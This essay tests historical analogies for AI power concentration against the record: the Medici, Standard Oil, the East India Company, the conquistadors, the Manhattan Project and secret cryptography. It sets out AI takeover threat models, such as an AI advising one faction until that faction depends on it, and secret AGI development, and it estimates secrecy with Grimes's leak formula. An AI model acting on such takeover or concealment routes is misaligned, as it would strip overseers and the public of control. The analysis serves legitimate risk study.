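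There is direct testimony that Cosimo hid his influence deliberately. Vespasiano da Bisticci, a bookseller who knew him well, wrote that when Cosimo wanted something done, he made the idea seem to come from somebody else to avoid envy. This fooled few people who mattered. Pope Pius II, who visited Florence in 1459, described Cosimo as a king in everything but name. Cosimo's opponents knew that the Medici had gained control through the way officials were selected, and in 1466, after his death, they had about 400 citizens sign an oath calling for a return to genuine selection by lot.

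The rule of Augustus in Rome and Cosimo de' Medici in Florence was "hidden" mostly in the sense that it was not formally acknowledged. This pattern may partly reflect selection bias, since histories would not record a hidden ruler whom nobody saw through as one. But it still counts against citing either man as evidence that elites can rule without the public's knowledge.

Cosimo may be more useful for thinking about how power builds up. In *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici* (1993), John Padgett and Christopher Ansell mapped the marriages, loans and business partnerships of Florence's leading families. The Medici's supporters had many ties to the Medici but few to one another, so they could hardly act together except through the family. A frontier AI developer could gain a similar position if ministries, banks and armies all came to depend on it. For now, those customers can usually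 switch to a competing developer, whereas a Florentine family could not easily undo a marriage.

### Firms that pretended to compete

Standard Oil, which John D. Rockefeller founded in 1870, refined crude oil into kerosene for lamps. It hid its control far more thoroughly than Cosimo did. In the 1870s it secretly bought several of its largest competitors, including Charles Pratt & Company in 1874, and let them go on trading under their old names. In 1879 Henry Rogers, one of Pratt's former partners, told a New York legislative committee that 90 to 95% of the country's refiners were "in harmony" with Standard.

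Other refiners kept ownership of their businesses but signed secret contracts. In 1876 a Cleveland firm, Scofield, Shurmer & Teagle, agreed to limit how much oil it refined in return for help from Standard. According to *The History of the Standard Oil Company* (1904), by the journalist Ida Tarbell, the partners were to tell nobody about the deal, not even their wives. The deal became public in 1880, when the firm had refined more than its share and Standard went to court to enforce the agreement.

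In 1901 Standard bought the Cleveland firm outright and turned it into the Republic Oil Company, which advertised itself as independent of the Standard trust. Two other Standard companies had divided Missouri between them, and Republic sold in both halves to customers who wanted to avoid Standard. One of the two, Waters-Pierce, had won back its licence to trade in Texas in 1900 by telling officials it had cut its ties with Standard. Herbert Hadley, Missouri's attorney general, sued all three companies in 1905. The testimony he collected showed that Standard still owned most of Waters-Pierce, through a man who held the shares in his own name. A Texas jury then fined Waters-Pierce more than $1.6 million.

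The federal government had brought its own case in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered Standard broken up into 34 companies. By then its share of American refining had already fallen from about 90% around 1880 to about two-thirds, largely because new companies had grown up around the oil fields of Texas and the Gulf Coast.

Writers on AI tend to cite Rockefeller for his wealth or for the break-up, so the secret firms are another case included here only to test the concealment claim. They support it better than Augustus or Cosimo does. Buyers were deceived about who owned Republic, and a false statement to the state of Texas is strong evidence of intent. However, Standard hid only its ownership of particular firms, which helped it extend a dominance that was already notorious. A fake independent was useful only because so many customers already hated the trust.

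An AI company could copy this by secretly controlling a competitor or a firm that tests AI systems for safety. Investigators would probably have to expose it as Hadley did, with ownership records and sworn testimony. They might also be able to show that two supposedly separate products run on the same model, a check that was not available for kerosene. But a developer may not need to own its competitors to influence them if they build their products on its models.

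### Rockefeller's fortune and today's

Most comparisons between AI and the age of Rockefeller are about money. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, uses Rockefeller as a benchmark for one American's wealth relative to the country's. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, worries that a few people could become rich enough to control government policy, while ordinary citizens lose their influence because the economy no longer needs their work. He imagines AI and chip companies worth about $30 trillion and personal fortunes "well into the trillions".

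The same comparison appeared later in the year in The Economist's *Could AI’s leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* (April 2026) and MarketWatch's *Elon Musk is now richer than any American ever* (October 2026). All three divide a fortune by the country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what it produces in a year.

| Source | Date | Rockefeller at his peak | Elon Musk |
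|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2026 | about 2% of US GDP, or $600 billion today | about $700 billion |
| The Economist | April 2026 | about 1.5% of US GDP | perhaps richer than Rockefeller, depending on the method |
| MarketWatch | October 2026 | 2.3% of US GDP in 1913 | $1.02 trillion, or 3.1% of US GDP |

Estimates for Rockefeller vary because nobody knows exactly what he owned, while Musk's figure changes with the share prices of his companies. Musk's fortune reached $1.32 trillion in June 2026 and fell below $700 billion in August. Those amounts are about 4.1% and less than 2.2% of the GDP figure that MarketWatch uses. By this measure, Musk was ahead of Rockefeller in June, behind him in August and ahead again in October. An essay from the Stone Center (2025), a research centre on inequality, concluded in July 2025 that Rockefeller had probably been richer.

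The economist Paul Krugman (2026), in *Meet the New Bosses, Worse Than the Old Bosses*, made a broader comparison that depends less on one man's shares. He compared the five richest Americans of 1918 with the fifteen richest of 2025, since the population had more than tripled. The modern group was much richer relative to both GDP and the country's total wealth. The second measure matters because a fortune is a stock and GDP is a yearly flow, and Amodei admits in a footnote that dividing one by the other is not comparing like with like.

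So Amodei is right that today's largest fortunes match or exceed Rockefeller's, but they don't come mainly from AI. Most of Musk's wealth is in SpaceX and Tesla, and the people who run the best-known AI companies own much less. The Economist picked five American tycoons for each of 11 technologies since the railways. It ranked them by their wealth, their companies' revenue, market value and number of employees, and a judgement of how firmly they controlled those companies. Henry Ford came first and Musk eighth. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were in the bottom half.

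The three men rank low partly because none of them has much control over his company. OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in 2023, Amodei owns only a small stake in Anthropic, and Hassabis has a boss. They also rank low because their companies employ few people, whereas Ford employed about 0.15% of the American population in 1925. The Economist counts a large workforce as a source of power. By Hadshar's argument, it also limits power, because Ford needed those workers and they could stop work. In a ranking based on that argument, a small staff would count as a warning sign, and the three men might move up.

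Rockefeller's history shows why wealth is a poor measure of control. MarketWatch dates the peak of his wealth to 1913, two years after the Supreme Court broke up his company. He had lost much of his power over the oil industry but was richer than ever, because he kept his shares in the separate companies and their value rose.

The case also fits badly with theories of hidden power. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, compares the AI industry to the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth-century era of great industrial fortunes, and reports Amodei's unease at how suddenly and accidentally power has become concentrated. If he is right, nobody planned this concentration. But he heads an AI company, so he might well prefer that explanation.

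### A company that governed a country

The East India Company is the usual example of a business that turned into a government. Gautam Mukunda, who writes about management for Bloomberg, uses it in The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* to argue that AI companies are competing for political power as well as customers. Mukunda cites AI executives' presence at the G7 summit in Evian and the more than $29 million that AI billionaires spent on a single congressional primary in New York, and concludes that governments should limit the industry's power now.

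Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1686 the Company went to war with the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India, and lost so badly that its envoys had to beg the emperor's pardon and pay a fine. By the 1750s the empire had broken into competing provinces. In 1757 the Company's commander, Robert Clive, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey after making a deal with one of the ruler's generals. In 1765 the emperor, who by then had little choice, gave the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Clive expected a profit of about £1.65 million a year. When famine struck in 1769 and 1770, the Company raised taxes, and between one and ten million people died.

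At first the Company governed Bengal in the name of its nawab, the provincial ruler. Mukunda does not mention this, but it is the clearest evidence of deliberate concealment in any of these cases. In 1767 Clive, who was then in charge, wrote to his colleagues that the nawab had only the name and shadow of authority left, and instructed them that "this shadow, it is indispensably necessary we should seem to venerate". He feared that other European powers would object if the Company ruled openly. But the Company's power can hardly have been a secret in London, because in the same year Parliament made it hand over £400,000 a year from its new wealth.

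The British state took back control in stages. In 1772 the Company ran out of money and asked for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and attached conditions in the Regulating Act of 1773. The Act named a governor-general and a council to run Bengal, provided for a royal court in Calcutta, and made the directors show ministers their letters from India about government and revenue. The India Act of 1784 created a Board of Control in London, which could give the Company orders on civil, military and tax matters. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Government of India Act of 1858 transferred the Company's territory and army to the Crown.

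These dates weaken part of Mukunda's argument. The column describes a corporation "answerable only to its shareholders" with an army of 260,000, about twice the size of Britain's. The army reached that size only in the early 1800s, when the Board of Control had been supervising the Company for nearly twenty years. So the Company was strongest militarily when it was no longer independent of the state. Its money in politics did not prevent state supervision either. Mukunda writes that in the 1770s almost one in four members of the Commons owned shares in the Company or took a salary from it, yet Parliament passed the first Act in that decade.

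The comparison is strongest on access to information. A letter from Calcutta took about six months to reach London, so ministers depended on what the Company chose to tell them, and the rule about sharing letters was meant to fix that. Governments today have a similar problem with AI companies, which know far more about their unreleased models than any regulator does. The two cases differ most in the use of force. The Company's charter allowed it to make war, and it conquered people thousands of miles from the government that was supposed to restrain it. AI companies have no such permission, and their headquarters and most of their data centres are where police can easily reach them.

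The British state did not solve the problem either. It abolished the Company's rule with the Act of 1858, 93 years after the Company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and it acted mainly when the Company ran out of money or lost control of its army. The Act did not give Indians a vote, and for a farmer in Bengal it replaced one distant group of rulers with another. Someone who worries that AI will leave most people powerless should therefore ask who would control AI after a government takes it over.

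### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The most ambitious of these analogies concerns AI systems themselves rather than the people who own them. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 essay for the research project AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo argues against a view he had often heard, that an AI could take over the world only if it had godlike technology or more power than everyone else combined. He thinks three conquests of the early 1500s show otherwise.

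Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in the emperor's palace and ruled through him for some months, until a revolt drove the Spaniards out of the capital, Tenochtitlan. In 1521 he returned with a huge army of local allies and captured the city. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, at the end of a civil war. He ambushed the emperor at a meeting, gave orders through him, later killed him, and then governed through puppet rulers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, sometimes from enemies who had more cannons than he did.

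Kokotajlo concludes from his historical cases that a small force can conquer a large region even if it has a tiny fraction of the region's resources, only somewhat better technology and cunning, little prior knowledge of the place, and members who are fighting one another. He infers that a takeover by a small AI in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people think. He opens the essay by saying that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI, though he calls them "suggestive".

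He had also read only Wikipedia articles, as he admits in a follow-up, *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. Before reading a nineteenth-century history of the two American conquests, he wrote down what he expected to find, so that he could not later persuade himself that it had supported him all along. Few people who argue from history do this. But the book was an odd choice, since it came out long before historians did their main work on disease and local allies, the two subjects his critics cared about most.

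#### Disease

Readers objected at once that the Spanish conquests were due in large part to smallpox. A history textbook, Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, attributes the fall of Tenochtitlan as much to the epidemic there as to Spanish weapons and strategy. In Peru, disease had probably killed the previous emperor and his heir a few years before Pizarro came, and their deaths started the civil war.

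Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had held their emperor hostage, that it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that he still had to fight his way into a city full of defenders. This argument is fair for Mexico but applies less well to Peru. Kokotajlo accepted that disease might have helped by spreading chaos, and suggested that the lesson might need the words "combined with general chaos and disruption".

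How much that concession weakens his argument depends on what an epidemic does to a state. If losing half its people only halves an empire's strength, the Aztecs were still vastly stronger than 500 Spaniards, and their defeat remains surprising. But if an epidemic kills the emperor, the generals and the people who bring in the harvest, the state may be unable to act at all, whatever its size. Peru looks more like the second case. For AI, the lesson would be that a takeover is most likely to succeed against a society that something else has already disabled.

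Kokotajlo's other answer was that Afonso had no help from disease. But according to the London Review Bookshop's summary of *Empires of the Weak*, the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority in this period, and that they dominated the sea by default because the large Asian states cared mostly about land. If so, Afonso succeeded partly because he wanted things that the great empires did not much value. This doesn't explain everything, since the sultan of Bijapur fought hard to keep the port of Goa, but it would mean that the one case without an epidemic also has a special explanation.

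#### Allies

The more damaging reply to the story of 500 men defeating an empire of millions is that local warriors made up nearly all of the attacking army. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés attacked Tenochtitlan in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, roughly 1% of his force, and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so the two sides may have been about equal in size.

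More generally, small bands of adventurers and chartered companies led Europe's expansion and relied on cultivating local allies, according to the New York Journal of Books' review of Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*. The historian Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that the peoples of Mexico were enemies of one another and sought out the Spaniards for their own wars. The people of Tlaxcala, Cortés's most important allies, had been fighting the Aztecs for generations. They could reasonably think of the Aztecs' defeat in 1521 as their own victory, and they kept a privileged status under Spanish rule.

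Kokotajlo had noticed the conquistadors' allies from the beginning, and he made them central in a talk a few months later. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror starts small, and each victory brings in allies for the next battle. On this account, an AI could take over without an army of robots by advising one human faction until that faction won. By then the faction might depend on the AI so heavily that the AI was in charge.

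This analogy is better than the original one, but it supports a different fear from Hadshar's. Hadshar worries that AI will let rulers do without human supporters, whereas Cortés depended on them. His case shows how a minority can come to dominate a coalition, which requires allies who hate a local enemy more than they fear the newcomer. Unlike the Tlaxcalans, people deciding whether to rely on a powerful AI system could read about this case first.

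The lesson about infighting applies more directly to AI. Pizarro fell out with his partner Diego de Almagro, whose followers murdered Pizarro in 1541, and the Spaniards in Peru fought one another for years. Spain still kept Peru, and the competition among the conquerors did very little to help the Incas. This precedent is relevant because Hadshar lists competition between AI companies as a reason why power might stay spread out.

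#### The expeditions that failed

After Kokotajlo's talk, someone asked whether any conquistadors had tried and failed. He guessed that six to twelve parties had "wandered around the Americas and didn't really find much", and thought there were no other empires for them to fail against. In the essay, he had given a reason to think his cases were not cherry-picked. He had predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be a third such conqueror, then went looking and found Afonso. This was a real prediction, but he was looking for successful conquerors, so his search would not have turned up those who failed.

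Many attempts at conquest failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander whom Spain's governor in Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four of them came back. Hernando de Soto, who had grown rich with Pizarro in Peru, spent three years fighting his way across what is now the southern United States and died there having gained nothing. In Chile the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, in 1553 and kept their independence for more than three centuries. Afonso failed to take Calicut in 1510 and Aden in 1513, and without Aden the Portuguese never fully closed the Red Sea to other traders.

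None of this weakens the essay as an existence proof. Even after a large allowance for disease, Peru is a serious counterexample to the claim that a small group can never bring down a great empire without overwhelming technology. One well-documented case can also show a mechanism, such as the hostage emperor or the bags of names in Florence, in enough detail for people to look for it elsewhere, but it cannot show how often the mechanism works.

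If 50 expeditions each had a 5% chance of conquering a large state, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If each had a 50% chance, at least one success would be almost certain. So a reader who knows only that somebody succeeded has learned almost nothing about whether the odds were 5% or 50%. That difference matters a great deal to a would-be conqueror, or to a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a takeover. Estimating the odds requires counting the failures too, and those are easy to miss. Much of what historians know about Narváez's failed expedition comes from a book by one of its four survivors.

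## Secret programmes, and how long a large secret lasts

Whether a hidden group could run a country depends partly on how well large groups keep secrets. People on both sides of that question often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Most Americans first heard of it on 6 August 1945, when the White House announced the bombing of Hiroshima, but Soviet intelligence had by then known about it for more than three years.

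### Who knew about the bomb

In March 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt authorised the project in a short note to Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science. The note required "absolute secrecy". The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to read those words as a mandate for more secrecy than any earlier American programme had.

The Manhattan Project was far too big to hide physically. Its contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944, according to *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013), and estimates of the peak go up to about 130,000. Turnover was also high, with about a fifth of the construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, leaving in an average month. Wellerstein estimates that 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945.

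Most of the Manhattan Project's workers could not have given the secret away, because they didn't know it. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Spotlight* says that only project officials and top scientists understood what the work was for. One man asked at his job interview what he would be doing at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, and learned only that it was secret.

The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) summarises the Manhattan Project's official history, which records more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached someone who should not have had it. Most seem to have been accidents. In 1943 several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. In March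 1944 a Cleveland newspaper printed a story about a forbidden city in New Mexico run by a "second Einstein". The public did not learn from these leaks that the government was building an atomic bomb. Wartime censors had asked newspapers not to mention atomic research.

Congress paid for the bomb, mostly without knowing it. At first officials took money that Congress had approved for other purposes. By 1944 that was no longer enough, so the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, and his colleagues briefed a few congressional leaders and asked them to hide the next payment. The journalist Catie Edmondson describes what followed in an interview, Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Seven or eight members knew that $800 million for the bomb was in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". One senator got his invitation by telephone an hour before the meeting,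 with instructions not to tell his staff where he was going. When the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, caught a colleague telling a reporter about the money, he told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter didn't. Edmondson read the floor debates on the bill and found that nobody had asked about the item. (The historian Barton Bernstein (2024), in *How Not to Do History by the New York Times*, objects to the newspaper's presentation of her account as a discovery.)

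The other members of Congress knew there was a secret. In an internal War Department memo, Patterson (1945) warned of "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress about the project's size and cost, and about the lack of official explanation. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who investigated military waste on trips he paid for himself, repeatedly asked to see Oak Ridge but wasn't allowed in until 1945, a few months before Hiroshima.

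Harry Truman, then a senator, led a committee that looked for waste in the war effort. The War Department refused to let the committee visit Hanford, and Stimson persuaded Truman to drop the matter. In July 1943 Truman wrote to a federal judge that the land at Hanford was for a plant to make a terrific explosion for a secret weapon. The letter was itself a serious leak, and it shows that the Atomic Heritage Foundation slightly overstates the case when it says Truman knew no details of the project until Roosevelt died in April 1945. But he served as vice-president for almost twelve weeks without a briefing. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, he got a full one on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became president.

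The project's purpose stayed secret from Congress mainly because members deferred to people they trusted during a war. They could see that the government was spending enormous sums on something, and they agreed not to press. This is weaker evidence for the power of concealment than the phrase "secret from Congress" suggests, but it is hardly more comforting. The reporter Tim Weiner argues that the 1944 item was the first case of what became the "black budget", the secret spending that now pays for some intelligence work.

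The Soviet Union learned far more. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) lists what its spies obtained. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, Britain's secret study of whether a bomb was feasible. American scientists saw the same work at about the same time. In March 1943 Soviet physicists learned that a reactor would produce plutonium and that plutonium could be used in a bomb. By October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, had given the Soviets a very detailed description of the type of bomb dropped on Nagasaki. One Soviet estimate put the total material obtained at 10,000 typed pages. Historians often estimate that the spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years.

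American security officers opened letters and listened to telephone calls at Los Alamos but caught no spies, Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Why spy?* When Truman told Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, the Soviets already knew, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

### Lessons for AI developers

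Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, was the first person to try to keep the bomb secret. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and saw that it might make a weapon. Katja Grace studied his efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to see whether they held lessons for people worried about AI, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives her conclusions. Szilard took out a secret patent in 1934, either to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, but it did neither. He had more success persuading other physicists to hold back sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused. Joliot-Curie's team published a paper in April 1939 showing that a chain reaction was possible, and several countries started nuclear programmes as a result.

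Joliot-Curie's silence would probably not have gained much time. Ord reports that once physicists heard about fission (the splitting of uranium atoms), Joliot-Curie, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. When several people are about to have the same idea, secrecy works only if all of them keep quiet. According to *Scientists with a secret* in Physics Today, physicists' self-censorship became fairly complete only more than a year after the first attempt, in spring 1939.

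Szilard's greatest success was persuading Fermi not to publish the finding that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly, so they relied on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. The correct result for graphite was nevertheless public by 1940, when Soviet physicists published it in an American journal, but apparently nobody who needed it noticed. Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

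Soviet scientists also guessed from the secrecy itself that the Americans were working on a bomb, because the names of leading physicists had disappeared from the journals.

Ord's lesson for AI is that ideas will leak. He considers a plan in which a developer first makes its AI systems more powerful and works out how to control them just before they reach general intelligence. He argues that even with security as good as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would reach rivals between two months and two years after each breakthrough. The leading developer would have almost no time to spare, so safety work has to happen alongside capabilities work.

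The evidence supports the first part of this argument better than the second. Soviet spies had most of what they needed by 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949, because it also had to find uranium and build reactors. Britain took until 1952, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. If the main obstacle for an AI developer's rivals is a shortage of chips and data centres, a leaked idea may still leave them years behind. But a thief who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the finished product, whereas the Soviet Union still had to build its own plants to make plutonium. Ord's advice still seems sensible, since nobody can count on a long lead, but his "two months to two years" measures how fast ideas travelled rather than how soon a rival caught up.

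Ord also notes, as an objection to his own lesson, that only the Soviets spied this well and that they had unusual advantages, such as communist sympathisers in British and American universities. He still guesses that spying will stay effective, partly because a new belief, for example that technology should be open, could motivate leakers as communism once did.

Kokotajlo, who wrote the essay about the conquistadors, makes a more political argument in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects its developer to keep it secret for months, for fear of public backlash, competitors and being shut down by the government, while using it to build even stronger systems. A few dozen people would have to judge whether those systems were trustworthy,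 and a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide how to respond. He predicts that the company would let the president in on the secret, because a president who was already involved would treat a whistleblower as a traitor.

Kokotajlo cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent. He writes that its leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding, and that they succeeded there but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. Secrecy that works against a country's own legislature but not its main rival removes oversight for little benefit. Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought announcements would make rivals race harder, but he now thinks they will race as hard as they can regardless. He wants companies to publish what their best internal systems can do, explain why they consider those systems safe, and give at least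 ten thousand outside researchers access, while keeping the weights private.

The historical comparison needs some correction, because the leaders of Congress knew about the atomic bomb and helped to hide it, and the Soviet Union was an ally at the time. Germany and Japan, which the United States was fighting, seem to have learned very little through espionage. Secrecy failed against the country that had sympathisers inside the project, which doesn't show that it fails against any determined rival. A company whose competitors have no spies might well keep its methods secret for some time.

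Ord and Kokotajlo also disagree about what a developer would reveal by announcing AGI. Ord thinks that one of the most important secrets about the bomb was that it was feasible, because governments did not want to spend a fortune on something that might not work. The Soviets expanded their programme in 1942, after learning that others were working on a bomb, and again right after Hiroshima. By that reasoning, a developer that announces AGI tells every government that the investment will pay off. Kokotajlo would have to reply that governments already believe this. Their disagreement may depend mainly on whether they do, and the history of the bomb cannot show what rival governments think now.

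Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied early proposals for international control of the bomb, think secrecy can also severely damage an organisation's ability to deliberate. Ord gives the example of Bush, who told the project's scientists not to discuss or suggest policy, although some of them were thinking harder than the politicians about what the bomb would do to the world.

### Secret discoveries in cryptography

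People who suspect that governments have a hidden technical lead can find better support in cryptography, the study of codes, because a new idea about codes may take only a few mathematicians, while a bomb takes factories.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that need. Anyone can lock a message with a key the recipient has published, but only the recipient can unlock it. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a key in public in 1974.

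Outsiders soon made the same discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with a method much like Williamson's. In 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found nearly the same method as Cocks's and named it RSA after themselves. GCHQ did not reveal until December 1997 that its own staff had been first.

GCHQ's lead therefore lasted between two and six years, depending on the discovery, but its existence stayed secret for 27 years. The two periods are easy to confuse, and only the length of the lead matters to someone who fears that a state is ahead of everyone else today. GCHQ seems to have done little with its lead, partly because the computers of the time were slow.

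American cryptographers kept a longer lead. In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES). By 1974 the designers knew about differential cryptanalysis, an attack that works out a key by tracking how differences between messages affect their encrypted versions. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, knew about it too. IBM strengthened DES against the attack and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the reason secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack and published it in 1990, at least 16 years after IBM learned of it. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed this history and explained that if IBM had published the design criteria, it would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost its advantage.

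This secret did leave a trace in the public design of DES. Biham and Shamir noticed that DES resisted their attack unusually well and that small changes to its tables made it much weaker. Someone who believes in a hidden lead should look for this kind of evidence, because the design was hard to explain unless its designers had known about the attack.

In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published a different attack, linear cryptanalysis. DES was not especially strong against it, which suggests that neither IBM nor the NSA had thought of it in the 1970s. In 1995 the NSA corrected a flaw in a standard for making digital fingerprints of files, without saying what the flaw was. Three years later, two French researchers published an attack on the uncorrected version.

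These leads ran from two years to at least 16. The list probably understates how long secret leads last, because it can't include discoveries that outsiders still haven't matched. Each lead ended when outsiders had the same idea, not because somebody leaked. Outsiders tend to have the same idea sooner in a field where many able people work on similar problems, as they now do in AI. Kokotajlo guesses that AI companies usually announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it.

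### A formula for exposure

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), by the physicist David Robert Grimes, gives a formula for estimating how long a secret will last from the number of people who know it. Grimes wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a hidden cure for cancer would involve too many people to stay secret. The same formula can make the worry about AI more precise.

Suppose that N people know a secret, and that each has a small chance p of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that one person keeps quiet for the year is 1 − p. If people leak independently of one another, the chance that all of them keep quiet is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)ᴺ. So the chance of at least one leak in a year is

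φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Grimes then treats φ as the average number of fatal leaks per year and assumes that they happen at random at that steady rate. For such events, the chance of none in t years is exp(−tφ), where exp is the exponential function. The chance L that the secret has come out by then is

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ))

To estimate p, Grimes used three secrets that insiders exposed: PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated; and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out, and calculated p from how long it had lasted and how many people might have known. The results were 4.09 in a million per person per year for PRISM (30,000 people, six years), 4.20 in a million for Tuskegee (6,700 people, 25 years) and 245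 in a million for the FBI case (500 people, six years). Grimes used the lowest figure, to be as generous as possible to conspirators.

The paper contained a mathematical error. Within days a reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that the formula fails when the number of people changes over time. In some of Grimes's curves, the chance that a secret had already come out fell as conspirators died, which is impossible because a secret that has come out stays out. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced tφ with the sum of φ over time, ∫φ(t)dt. The two are the same when the number of people is fixed, so the formula above stands.

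For 130,000 people, (1 − 0.00000409)¹³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.588, which makes φ about 0.412 a year. Over three years, tφ is 1.237 and exp(−1.237) is 0.290, so L is about 71%. For 1,000 people, φ is about 0.0041 a year, and L over the same three years is about 1.2%.

This quantifies the argument that automation makes secrets easier to keep. A large project needs many people, any of whom might expose it. If AI systems do most of the work, fewer people need to know, and the chance of exposure falls even if those who remain are no more discreet. In a small group, cutting the number of people to a tenth cuts the risk to about a tenth. In a very large group, the first cuts help less. Halving a workforce of 130,000 would reduce the three-year risk only from 71% to 50%.

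| People who might expose the secret | Number | Chance of exposure in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who had worked on the Manhattan Project by August 1945 | 485,000 | 92% |
| Its workforce at the peak | 130,000 | 71% |
| Its average workforce over three years | 73,000 | 54% |
| The highest estimate of its scientists | 10,000 | 11% |
| A largely automated project | 1,000 | 1.2% |
| A few dozen insiders, as Kokotajlo expects | 50 | 0.06% |

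The argument assumes that the AI systems do not leak. Kokotajlo asks whether developers should train AI systems to alert the public or the government if they discover that someone has corrupted them. A project full of such systems might be harder to hide than one full of people. The argument also assumes that p, each person's chance of leaking, stays the same. Leaders who need only 50 people can pick the most loyal, which lowers p, but each of the 50 will know much more than a welder at Oak Ridge did.

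#### How far to trust the numbers

The Manhattan Project went three years without public exposure. Grimes's formula gives that a 29% chance with 130,000 people, so the outcome is mildly surprising but doesn't refute the formula. Grimes adds that only people who know enough to give the secret away should count, and most of the workers didn't. If 10,000 or fewer did, the formula predicts that the secret would probably last that long. The case is a weak test of the formula because it fits such different headcounts.

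Grimes calculated p by counting the NSA's entire staff, although he accepts that far fewer people probably knew about PRISM. Using that p while counting only the informed people in a new case is inconsistent. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, p would be about 100 times higher, and a secret known to 1,000 people would have about a 63% chance of exposure in three years instead of 1.2%. The figure of 300 is invented, but the example shows that the estimated risk of exposure for a small AI project could be too low by a factor of fifty.

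All three source cases are also secrets that came out, and this selection bias makes p too high. Grimes admits the possibility but thinks his other generous choices outweigh it. In the comments on the paper, one reader objected that three cases could not give a general value of p when one estimate was more than 50 times the others. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none.

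Britain's wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park is a useful fourth case. Nearly 10,000 people worked there by 1945, and the British public learned of its success against German ciphers only in 1974, from a book by a former intelligence officer. Grimes's method gives a p of about 2.4 in a million for those 29 years, a little over half his own figure. His estimate is therefore roughly consistent with a famously well-kept secret, at least if the whole staff is counted. But this secret also came out eventually, so including it does not remove the bias.

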